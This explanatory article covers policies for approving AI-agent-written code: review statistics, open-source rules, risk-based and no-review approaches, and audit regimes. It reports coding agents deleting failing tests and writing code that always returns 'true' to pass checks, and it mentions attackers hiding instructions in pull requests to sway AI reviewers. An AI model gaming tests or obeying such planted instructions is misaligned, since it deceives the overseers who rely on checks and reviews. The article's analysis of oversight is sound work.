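# Who approves agent-written code: AI approval and organizational review policies

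## What approving a code change means

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before the change joins the shared codebase. On GitHub, GitLab and similar platforms, a review can end in an approval, a formal sign-off that the platform records and can require. For years an approval usually meant that one engineer had vouched for another's work. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code, run commands and can submit the result themselves, now produce many of the changes. Since 2026, AI systems have also been able to give approvals that count. An organization that uses both coding agents and AI approvals has to decide who or what may approve which changes.

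### From pull request to production

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an Anthropic customer who was confused by a documentation page. The page implied that an Admin key could retrieve usage data for the Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, one of Anthropic's agents, whether a fix was already underway, and Claude Tag opened a pull request that corrected the page.

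A pull request (called a merge request on GitLab) is a proposed change to a codebase that goes through checks and review before the team accepts it. It shows the diff (the lines removed and added), a description, and a discussion thread. The shared version of the code doesn't change until someone accepts the request.

Opening a pull request usually starts automated tests and scans, called continuous integration (CI). A team can make any of these a required check, and the platform then blocks the change until the check passes. There is little to test in a documentation fix. A script can find a broken link but won't detect a false sentence about Admin keys.

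Code Review, Anthropic's AI reviewer, then read the pull request and found no blocking issues. An AI reviewer's comments may have no formal force. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* teaches an arrangement in which findings neither approve nor block a change, and the platform still requires approval from a code owner, the person or team that a file in the repository lists as reviewer for that part of the code. In the Admin key case, a documentation reviewer signed off (Help Net Security does not specify whether this was a person). The pull request then passed Claude Approvals, which checks a change against the team's written approval policy. It was merged that evening, meaning it was accepted into a shared branch, the version of the code that everyone else builds on.

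Merged code has often not reached any user yet. Anthropic described the remaining steps to release for its Claude Code product in a post of 15 October 2026, which @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarizes in Japanese. A merge queue reruns every check against the newest shared version with the change applied, because two pull requests can each pass alone and still break the program together. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's own employees first, behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. It then goes to an early public release channel, and then to the stable one. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch the flag off or return to the previous build.

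Approval is one of several layers of protection, and Anthropic says each layer catches some problems and misses others. A team without feature flags or staged releases has fewer chances to recover from a bad merge, so its approvals have to catch more.

### The jobs that one approval does

When an engineer approves a code change, the platform records the engineer's name, the time and the approval. That approval covers at least four separate jobs, which people rarely distinguish because one colleague normally did all of them in the same few minutes.

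The most familiar part of approving a change is checking that it works. Machines already do much of this. Tests run on every pull request, and an AI reviewer can read the diff against the rest of the repository, which a hurried colleague may skip. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide by GitHub developer advocate Andrea Griffiths, recommends letting GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, go first to find mechanical faults such as missing error handling and mismatched types. Griffiths treats that pass as a prerequisite for human review, not a substitute. She says it can miss code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, such as code that lacks a permission check on a path no test reaches. She also warns that an agent with failing tests may remove them. One of her remedies is to require a new test that fails on the old code. A machine can run that test,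 but somebody still has to judge whether it tests the right thing.

Agreeing that a change should exist is separate from checking that its code is correct. Flawless code can duplicate a function the team already has or settle a product question that nobody meant to settle. For example, instead of fixing its documentation, Anthropic could conceivably have left the page alone and made Admin keys retrieve the data. Choosing between the two requires knowledge of product plans, which tests don't contain. Griffiths likewise points out more generally that a coding agent doesn't know about a team's past incidents, or about operating constraints that nobody wrote into the repository.

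An AI reviewer can take on part of this second job. @IT reports that Anthropic's reviewer compares the diff with the intent stated in the pull request and checks whether the change solves the problem and fits the system. This check is weaker on an agent-written change, because the agent may also have written the stated intent. Teams could close some of the gap by writing more down, since much of what Griffiths calls judgment is unwritten knowledge that an AI reviewer could use if it were documented. People would still have to decide what the product should do.

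Authorization is permission to merge. A team can require, say, one approval before a pull request merges into a shared branch, and the platform counts the approvals. A machine can technically supply one. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes both an opinion and an authorization. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which has no effect on the merge. If an administrator has turned approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the required number. Copilot's reading of the code may be identical in both cases, but its approval counts because someone with authority over the repository decided in advance to allow it.

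When an AI approves a code change, a person has still authorized the class of changes it belongs to, but that person may never see the particular change that goes wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation warns that a team can even write a policy rule under which Claude approves a change that nothing has reviewed.

An approval's remaining job is to name someone who answers for the change. If the Admin key page turns out to be wrong again, a colleague can look up who approved it and ask why. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a team on which Claude assists with every pull request, so asking "Who made this change?" is no longer enough. Team members work out what they need to know, such as who caused a fault or why a decision went the way it did, and ask Claude. Claude can help with information, but answering for a change also means owing someone a repair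 or an explanation, and an AI system has no job to lose and no duty to a customer. If an approval names only a bot, the responsibility has to fall on a person the approval doesn't identify.

Review also spreads knowledge. According to @IT's summary, Anthropic's October post gives code review two roles, finding problems before release and sharing an understanding of the code across the team. When a colleague reads a change properly before approving it, both author and reviewer know the code, but if an agent wrote the change and an AI reviewer approved it, it may be that no person knows it.

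Human approvals have often done these jobs badly. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads", as ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports. Anthropic sells a product meant to fix this problem, so its claim deserves some skepticism. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier academic work showing that modern reviews tend to involve few reviewers, brief discussion and quick approval. A fair comparison would therefore set AI approval against the review a team actually gets, which on many teams is cursory.

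### A control that assumes two people

The approval rule exists to make sure that a second person has looked at a change. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running scripts automatically on a repository, could submit approving reviews. A developer could write a change, have a script approve it and merge it alone, and GitHub would record the requirement as met. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a setting that stops these approvals from counting, citing the risk of "merging a change that was not reviewed by another user" (GitHub, 2022). It left the old behaviour on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so administrators had to switch it off.

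Using that loophole took some deliberate effort, but with coding agents the same situation arises in ordinary work, without anyone trying to evade anything. An engineer asks an agent for a change, an AI reviewer comments on it, the agent fixes what the reviewer found, and an AI approval or a quick click from the same engineer meets the approval requirement. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Approvals, some settings allow a pull request to merge when only its author has looked at it, and a bot-written one to merge when no person has.

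Teams accept such arrangements because of the volume of changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) concedes that most teams want a person to approve every change, and argues that this was easy to keep up with when people wrote every line. Griffiths observes that the old loop of requesting a review, waiting for the code owner and merging breaks down once one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning. She reports that Copilot had carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent. According to @IT, Anthropic's main repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Few companies handle that many changes, and both GitHub and Anthropic profit from the conclusion that people cannot keep up. Still, the arithmetic is hard to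 dispute for any team whose output of changes grows much faster than its headcount.

### How often people review agent-written changes

The best public count comes from Duma and colleagues at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. They used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests labeled as written by an agent or a person, and kept only repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests that remained, 20,621 had no recorded review and 7,625 had reviews only from agents, together about 84% of the sample. People visibly took part in the other 5,350, or about 16%.

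The 84% figure may overstate how much agent code goes out unseen. According to the study, maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment, and the study counts a silent approval as no review. It also counts pull requests whether or not anyone merged them, so the figure includes proposals that never entered a shared branch. The figure may also understate the problem, because the study's human comments include short remarks such as "thanks" and commands that tell an agent to fix something. Those commands made up 28% of what people wrote on agent-written changes. A pull request can therefore count as having human participation when nobody evaluated the code.

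In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in the two kinds at surprisingly similar rates, 30.1% and 30.8%. Agents' work seems to get little review largely because pull requests in general get little, at least in public projects, many of which don't require an approval. But people took part in different ways. Among pull requests that received any review, 25.2% of the human-written ones were reviewed only by people, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones. Commands to agents made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written changes and 1.6% of those on human-written changes.

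Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or complexity of changes or measure whether review caught defects, and they caution that their results may not apply to other settings. Results could be quite different at a company with private repositories and mandatory approvals. The problem of evidence would remain, because a pull request's history doesn't show whether a silent maintainer read the code carefully or never opened it. An organization that wants to show that a person exercised judgment has to require some recorded act, and an approval without comments is only weak evidence of judgment.

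### From comments to approvals

AI reviewers moved from commenting to approving in under two years:

- 2025: Copilot's code review could leave comments on a pull request, but it could not approve one, and its reviews did not count toward required approvals.
- March 2026: Anthropic launched Code Review and said that approving pull requests remained a decision for people, as ITPro reported.
- 1 September 2026: GitHub let administrators authorize Copilot to give approvals that count, with the feature off by default.
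- 23 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Ship in beta, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows.

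## Three rules for who must approve

Teams that use agent-written code follow one of three rules. Many require a person to approve every change. Others require this only where a mistake would be serious, and let automated checks or an AI reviewer approve the rest. A few forbid human code review and rely on tests, written specifications and monitoring.

### A person approves every change

Large open-source projects have written some of the clearest policies on human responsibility, because strangers send them code and a small group of maintainers decides what to accept. The Linux kernel and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, both allow AI help but require a person to take responsibility for the result.

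Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid AI agents to add this line and require the person who adds it to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel developers agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit that human accountability was non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written rule, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

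LLVM requires contributors to read and review AI output before they ask anyone else to. Under its policy, "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable". LLVM also bans review tools that publish comments no person has checked, and agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. These bans rule out AI approval. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that helps maintain build files.

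LLVM's main reason is the time review takes. A contributor who submits AI output without reading it makes maintainers do that reading for free, which LLVM calls an "extractive contribution". LLVM also wants to train new maintainers, so it bars contributors from using AI tools to fix problems labeled "good first issue", which exist for newcomers to learn on.

Both projects put most of the duty on the contributor, whereas a company's platform settings usually put it on the approver. While kernel developers were drafting their guidelines in January 2026, Dan Carpenter proposed saying that every patch needs "careful review from multiple people" (mailing-list thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, 2026). The adopted text doesn't include this. Kernel patches still go through maintainers, but a company that copied only the kernel's AI rules would have a person who is responsible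 for each change and no guarantee that a second person would review it.

### A person approves only risky changes

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) makes the fullest case for matching human review to risk. He thinks the amount of review a change needs depends on what happens when it breaks, how long the code will live and how many people have to understand it. A configuration change might need an automated style check and a glance. A change to payments needs tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and a person who owns that system.

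Osmani takes a position between having a human read every line and letting agents write, review and judge code with nobody watching. Of the first, he writes, "That is over. The volume ended it". He opposes the second because models from the same family tend to share blind spots and can agree confidently on something wrong. He thinks people should keep the decisions that don't transfer to a model, such as whether a change is worth making and what to do about requirements that nobody wrote down. He says he holds this position loosely.

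Osmani has an agent sort incoming pull requests on his own open-source projects by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones it labels safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He doesn't let anything merge automatically, so a person still approves every change. A team could also vary how closely it reads changes without altering its approval rule.

Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a team that has gone further and now accepts an AI tool's approval as enough to merge. The team agreed that humans would always review changes to data models and APIs (the interfaces that other programs depend on), because those are the hardest to reverse. For other substantial changes, the author of the change decides whether to wait for a colleague, which gives the choice to the person with the most to gain from merging quickly. The team also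 admitted that its end-to-end tests were too flaky to rely on, so it relaxed human review before it had a dependable substitute. The account was written less than a week after the policy changed and contains no results.

### Nobody reviews the code

StrongDM, a company that makes access-management and security software, has a small AI team whose rule is that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how the team tries to make this safe. The team's agents soon learned to cheat on ordinary tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of how a user would work through a task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team estimates the fraction of all runs that would satisfy a user, which it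 calls "satisfaction".

The software controls access to other companies' services, so the team also had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and several Google products. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality-assurance team. He was less impressed by the price. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI usage for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

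McCarthy's post is evidence that three engineers can build working software this way, but he reports no defect or incident rates, so it isn't evidence that the software fails less often than reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), an essay on the StrongDM rule, argues that hiding the scenarios doesn't make the judge independent, because the same kind of system writes the code and decides whether it works. An agent can't memorize a hidden scenario, but the judge may still share the agent's misunderstanding of what a user wants. The people who shape the scenarios provide some independence, and the approach depends heavily on how well they shape them.

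Osmani describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans first, and an automated gate checks the code before it merges. But he has no large team or decade-old system to protect. Osmani expects that a company with many users would get much worse results if it copied him.

### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

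Monperrus, a software-engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the boldest academic argument in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He bases it on earlier studies and does not run a new one.

He begins with the goals researchers have identified for code review, which are finding defects, enforcing style, sharing knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can now serve all of these faster and more cheaply than people. Human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. He then argues that having agents write code and people approve it won't work, because plausible code hides errors that a person can't see by reading a diff. People end up approving code without properly checking it, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. Lastly, he says that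 review now takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and each defect that an agent catches leaves less for a person to find.

Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code, where a named person must bear legal accountability. He is arguing for approval by risk, with people approving a very small share of changes. But if people can't find the errors in agent-written code, their approval should give little assurance on a high-risk change either. He could reply that reviewers do poorly because they are overloaded, and would do better with fewer changes to read. That may be right, but then the problem is the volume of changes, which a team could also reduce by merging less.

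His evidence on capability is weaker than it looks. He relies on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects, on which the share solved by the best agents rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a problem someone has already reported, but a reviewer usually has to notice that something is wrong in a change whose tests pass. The c-CRAB benchmark tests reviewing directly, and Vaughan (2026) reports in *The End of Code Review?* that current review agents collectively handled only about 40% of its tasks. The benchmark dates from March 2026, so newer agents may do better.

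Monperrus also proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, so that fewer defects are missed than with a single agent. He concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to sway an AI reviewer, and that no defense fully solves this. In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley accepts that agents can replace the person who searches a diff for defects, but argues that review is still needed. In Crosley's view, Monperrus has shown who should look for bugs but has left open who should decide.

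### What 3,100 documents add

The arguments above come from a few prominent writers. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to gather the reasoning of thousands of practitioners for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and kept only those from 2025 and 2026. They then drew a random sample of 3,100 from the roughly 9,100 that remained. Three AI coders labeled each document. One looked for ways AI weakens review, another looked for ways AI strengthens it, and the third took a neutral view. Every label had to include a verbatim quote.

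This produced 4,838 labels. The researchers turned them into a causal diagram largely by hand, because an automated attempt gave shallow and repetitive results. The diagram has 26 factors and 67 links between them. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Cause | Effect on review that practitioners describe |
|---|---|
| More code per developer | Reviewers have more to read, so they skim and lose motivation |
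| Code that looks polished | Reviewers relax, approve faster and miss more |
| No human author who formed the intent | Reviewers must work out why the code exists, which is slow and draining |
| Distrust of AI-written code | Reviewers read more closely, catch more and take longer |
| Fully automated review | Changes merge sooner; practitioners dispute the effect on quality and security |
| A policy that demands careful review | Reviewers read more closely; waiting times rise if the policy covers every change and fall if it covers only risky ones |

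Several of the links form loops. For example, a reviewer who skims learns less about the code, which makes the next review harder to do well. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the team's expertise and process, not AI, determine whether review gets better or worse.

The study catalogs what people believe. It can't establish that any of the links is real, and the researchers describe their theory as proposed, not validated. They warn that vocal early adopters and vendors write much of this material, and that AI may have written some of it. They judge the theory by its credibility and usefulness and don't claim that it generalizes statistically. The study is most useful for showing which assumptions each approval rule depends on. For example, requiring a person to approve every change assumes that a heavier review load doesn't make reviewers read less carefully, which many practitioners deny.

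### When approvers do not read

Jez Humble, a co-author of the book *Continuous Delivery*, remarked sarcastically, "Code reviews and approvals have always involved a lot of theater". Bristowe cites the remark in *Code review is theater now* and argues that agents have made it truer. He recommends that teams write their quality and security requirements as automated checks that every deployment must pass, regardless of who wrote the code. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, so the advice suits his employer. Osmani's argument also points to a limit of this approach. Automated checks catch the failures that somebody thought to describe, so code can pass them all and still violate a requirement nobody wrote down.

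*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that human attention fades. It followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they asked for changes less often, and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Approval also rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which counts against the explanation that agents improved. Still, reviewers may have learned to recognize good agent work, or to leave the bad work to others. Approvals and comments don't measure how many defects got through.

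Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in their analysis of GitHub. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They present this as a conflict with Yu and colleagues, but both findings could be true, since more changes may get a review while each review gets shallower. In their data, whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

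When approvers don't read the changes, the every-change rule still names a person and stops someone with a single account from merging alone. That may be what an auditor wants, but the rule mostly fails to find defects. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describes an engineer facing 200 AI-generated pull requests a sprint, and another describes a careful review that takes 45 minutes. If a sprint is two weeks, a rough calculation gives 15 hours of reading every working day. The engineer will skip most of it, and the team will in effect have a risk-based rule in which tired people choose the risky changes on the spot. A team in this position should either merge less or decide openly which changes its people will read.

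A smaller fix is to ask the approver for something they can't do without looking at the change. In *Code review is dead, long live code review*, evnm suggests that agents could review a pull request first, and a colleague would then have to approve how the author dealt with each finding. This is less work than reading the whole diff, and it leaves some record of the colleague's judgment. But it directs the colleague only to problems the agents noticed.

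### What else would go with human review

Of the benefits of human review, agreement on design may best survive its loss, because a team can reach it earlier. Marek Zaremba-Pike, Photoroom's head of backend, argues in *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent* that a pull request is too late to agree on design, because someone has already decided where a feature lives and which parts of the system must change to fit it. When connections weren't closing at Photoroom, an agent proposed rewriting a whole layer of the software, and the engineers chose to restart the servers more often instead. Zaremba-Pike writes that "Sign-off is not ownership" and wants the accountable engineer to set the approach and the limits before the agent starts, except for tiny changes and experiments.

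Monperrus also assigns architecture to design documents and separate reviews, and StrongDM's engineers spend their time on specifications. All three camps could therefore have people agree on a design early, and much of the disagreement about design is about timing. A plan can't settle the unforeseen decisions an agent makes while it works.

Shared knowledge is harder to replace. The Atomic Object team worried about losing it, and about losing the step where a colleague ran the code and checked it against the requirements. The team still notified everyone of every pull request, so colleagues could learn from the changes but had no reason to. Monperrus argues that agents can explain any change on demand, more fully than a busy senior engineer would. He admits that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer, and suggests pair programming and mentoring. He also lists team awareness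 among the goals that agents can meet, but gives no separate argument for it.

An explanation on request may well be enough for an engineer fixing a fault at night. The Stanford essay raises a concern about later years, when the people asking may have gone so long without reading code that they can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. A similar concern applies to approval by risk. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that reviewers who focus only on intent and architecture gradually understand less of the code they run, even when they review carefully.

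### Questions that evidence could answer

A company with enough merged changes could measure most of what divides these positions.

- How many serious defects does a human approver find after the tests and an AI reviewer have passed a change? Sending a random share of such changes to human review, and comparing later failures, would give a number. Monperrus's argument implies that it is small for routine changes.
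- Do people catch fewer faults after approving many agent-written changes? Yu and colleagues' interpretation predicts that they do. A team could plant known faults in test pull requests and see who notices them.
- Can a team recognize a risky change before it merges? Applying a proposed rule to the changes behind past incidents would show how many it would have let through without a person. A large share would undermine approval by risk.
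- Do AI reviewers miss the same defects that coding agents introduce? If they do, adding more agents of the same kind buys little.
- Do hidden scenarios predict the faults that customers meet? StrongDM's approach needs them to, and the company could compare its satisfaction scores with its support records.
- Does it take longer to repair code that no person has read? Repair times for changes of similar size and importance, with and without a human reader, would test the claim that understanding is lost.

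## Approvals that audits and regulations require

Many companies can't choose an approval rule on engineering grounds alone. Investors, customers and card networks rely on their controls, and an outside auditor may want proof that someone approved a change before it reached users. These are five of the main sets of requirements:

- Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the management of US public companies assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors examine those controls under PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.
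- SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, mostly for its customers. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to systems.
- PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard for organizations that handle card data. Its current version is 4.0.1.
- NIST SP 800-53 is a US government catalog of security controls, which federal agencies apply to their systems.
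- SLSA is a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software. SLSA's *Source* requirements cover how changes enter a codebase.

### Separation of duties

A bookkeeper who can both add suppliers and pay them can steal by inventing a supplier. If two people split those tasks, either would need an accomplice to steal this way. Accountants call this division of tasks separation of duties, or segregation of duties, and GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* describes how other fields, including software, adopted it. For code, it means that no one party both makes and authorizes a change. The second party may also notice mistakes. The PCAOB acknowledges that people can still get around such controls by colluding.

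A rule may require a second person, a second account, or only an approval from someone authorized to give it. Ordinary human review usually meets all three requirements, so teams rarely had to distinguish them. But SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* describes an attacker who proposes a change from one account and approves it from a "sock puppet account". An AI reviewer with its own bot identity provides a second account and a separate reading of the code, but not a second person. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, argues that a separate set of objective eyes helps "whether it's human or AI-powered".

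Agent-written changes also make it unclear who the author is. If the engineer who prompted the agent doesn't count as the author, she can approve the change as an independent reviewer, and one person then controls all of it. A company that wants the author and reviewer to be different people should treat the person who prompted the agent as the author.

| Regime | What it requires for a code change | Could an AI reviewer meet it? |
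|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, under AS 2201 | Effective controls that the company designs; no set number of approvers | Possibly, if the auditor accepts it as an effective control |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | An authorized approval | Yes, if the company's written control allows it and the auditor finds that control suitable |
| PCI DSS, code review | For manual review, a second person and management approval; for automated review, no named second person | Plausibly as automated review, but not as manual review |
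| PCI DSS, separation of roles | Separate functions for development and production; older guidance accepts separate accounts | The rule concerns access more than review |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-5 and CM-3 | A recorded approval, and separation of the duties that the organization lists | Depends on what the organization has listed |
| SLSA Source Level 4 | Two people | No |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and financial systems

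Section 404 matters for a code change when the code can affect financial reports, as billing software can. Under AS 2201, auditors don't have to test a control if its failure couldn't plausibly cause a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. A company can therefore set a stricter approval rule for its billing code than for its marketing site.

Under AS 2201, the auditor judges whether the company's own controls can prevent or detect material errors and fraud when people with the "necessary authority and competence" operate them. The standard's paragraphs on testing controls do not prohibit one person from both developing and deploying code, although TianPan.co, a personal blog, presents section 404 as doing so. Requiring a second approver is an obvious way to meet the standard, but not the only one. A smaller company with too few employees to separate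 duties may use alternative controls, and the auditor evaluates whether those work.

AS 2201 refers to the person who performs a control, so an AI reviewer fits the standard awkwardly. A company could present the reviewer as an automated control. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on an individual, provided that the company's IT general controls are effective. Those controls govern who can access and change the company's systems, and they include approval of code changes. An automated invoice check is dependable partly because nobody can rewrite it unnoticed, so other automated controls would depend on the AI's approvals. The standard also treats complexity and significant judgment as factors that raise a control's risk, and higher risk calls for more evidence. I don't read the standard as ruling out AI approval, but an auditor could reasonably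 accept it for a change to an invoice's layout and refuse it for code that calculates revenue.

A company that wants to make this case can't rely on a clean record, because AS 2201 requires the auditor to test a control directly and not infer that it works from the absence of misstatements. Re-performing the control gives the strongest evidence. For an AI reviewer, that would presumably mean running it again on past changes, though its answer may vary between runs. A new control also has to operate long enough before the year-end assessment for the auditor to test it.

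### SOC 2 and the company's own wording

Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* reproduces CC8.1 as a single sentence, which says that the company authorizes, tests, approves and implements changes, among other steps, to meet its objectives. The sentence doesn't mention a second person or a number of approvers.

The AICPA, the American accountants' body that publishes the criteria, adds "points of focus" that illustrate what a criterion may involve. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* gives one as "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation". In its *SOC 2 Academy*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice also asks whether the company has a process for approving changes.

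The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the criteria themselves didn't change and that a company should consider which points of focus apply but needn't meet them all. Wolf & Company, another firm that does SOC work, nonetheless describes separation of duties as a new requirement. Its *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the revision emphasizes separation of duties, so that "no one can approve or test their own work". A company that lets an AI approve some changes should therefore expect a question about separation of duties and have an answer ready.

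Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria document doesn't define the controls. The company writes its own, and the auditor judges them. For example, in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the auditor examined METR's own description of its platform and whether the controls stated there were suitably designed. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, whereas a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

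The auditor can still reject a control that is too weak for the criterion, such as one that lets anybody merge anything. But once a company has a suitable control, it has to follow that control's exact wording. Suppose a company's policy requires an engineer other than the author to approve every change. If an administrator then turns on AI approvals, each change that only the AI approved breaks that policy, even though CC8.1 would have allowed a different policy. Openlane gives a similar example from access control, where an auditor asks for ten signed forms, finds nine, and records a deficiency. The company should change the written control before it changes the platform setting.

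### PCI DSS and the manual review rule

PCI DSS requires organizations to review bespoke and custom software, meaning software that they or a supplier develop for their own use, before releasing it. Under the rule reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, a manual reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, management can include someone formally responsible for release control who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review can involve three people.

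The three-person arrangement applies only if the code review is manual. WithPCI's copy of the parent requirement allows "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so a review by AI could plausibly count as automated and be exempt from that arrangement. PCI DSS change-control requirement 6.5.1 would still require documented approval by authorized parties for a change to production, so an AI review alone doesn't settle who may release the code.

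If a company approves changes by risk, with an AI reviewing routine changes and people reviewing dangerous ones, the rule for manual review still applies to the dangerous changes. Engineers who didn't write the code must review each change, and the company must add a step for management approval.

Assessors may also disagree about what counts as independent review. *Code Reviews*, by the payment-security firm SecurityMetrics, describes the requirement as manual or automatic review by someone other than the author. On that reading, an agent's review of its own code wouldn't qualify, and it is unclear whether a review by another session of the same model would. Automated review can also meet the requirement and still miss serious flaws. NetSPI's *Code Review* found that the scanning tools of its day satisfied an older version of the requirement but missed many authentication and authorization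 flaws that manual reviewers found.

Some organizations have policies stricter than the PCI standard. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, which follows the older PCI wording, requires that "individuals other than the originating code author" review code changes. Stanford would have to amend that requirement before an AI review could satisfy the policy.

PCI DSS separately requires different roles for production and for the environments where developers build and test. The guidance that GitHub quotes, from a 2023 post that predates version 4.0.1, allows one developer to have an administrator account in development and a second account with ordinary access in production. For a coding agent, the equivalent is credentials that can't deploy.

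### NIST SP 800-53 and the organization's own list

Kosli's *Deployment Approvals*, from a company that sells tools for recording such approvals, interprets control AC-5 as requiring that the person who approves a deployment not be the person who made the change. AC-5 itself requires only that the organization identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and set up access rights to match. If an agency has listed writing and approving code as separate duties, an AI approver won't meet its rule without an amendment. An agency that has listed only development and deployment has more freedom to use an AI approver.

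CM-3 covers the approval itself. It requires the organization to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, approve or reject it, and keep a record. It doesn't set the number of approvers. An AI could make the decision if the organization's documented process gave it that authority, but the organization must also name a group or other body to oversee change control. The federal official who accepts the system's security risk would also have to agree to let an AI approve changes, and might well refuse.

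### SLSA's two people

Of the five, only SLSA clearly requires human approval. At Source Level 4, its highest, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The trusted persons can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

An agent-written change needs approval from one other person if an engineer uploads it and takes responsibility for it, and from two people if the agent opens it under a bot identity. Approvals must also cover the final version, so people have to review the change again if an agent edits the code in response to a reviewer's comment.

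SLSA lets an organization allow a "trusted robot", which is automation authorized to act in explicitly defined contexts, to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. The examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside packages that a program relies on, and bots that move code between repositories. Treating a coding agent as a trusted robot would defeat the purpose of Level 4, which is to stop any one person from changing the software alone, because the agent writes whatever an engineer asks for, while Dependabot does a narrow job.

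A working draft of SLSA described a trusted robot as automation that could propose "and/or approve" changes, but the definition in version 1.2 doesn't mention approval. A company that uses AI approval can still aim for Source Level 3, which requires it to enforce its own technical controls continuously and document what they mean, but doesn't require a second person to review changes.

### Mirage Security's policy

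Mirage Security used to require an engineer to sign off on every pull request, but now lets an AI approve some of them. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* explains that its output of code changes had risen by 146%, adjusted for headcount, and that changes were queuing for human review. Mirage worked out the new policy with its SOC 2 auditors, Richey May.

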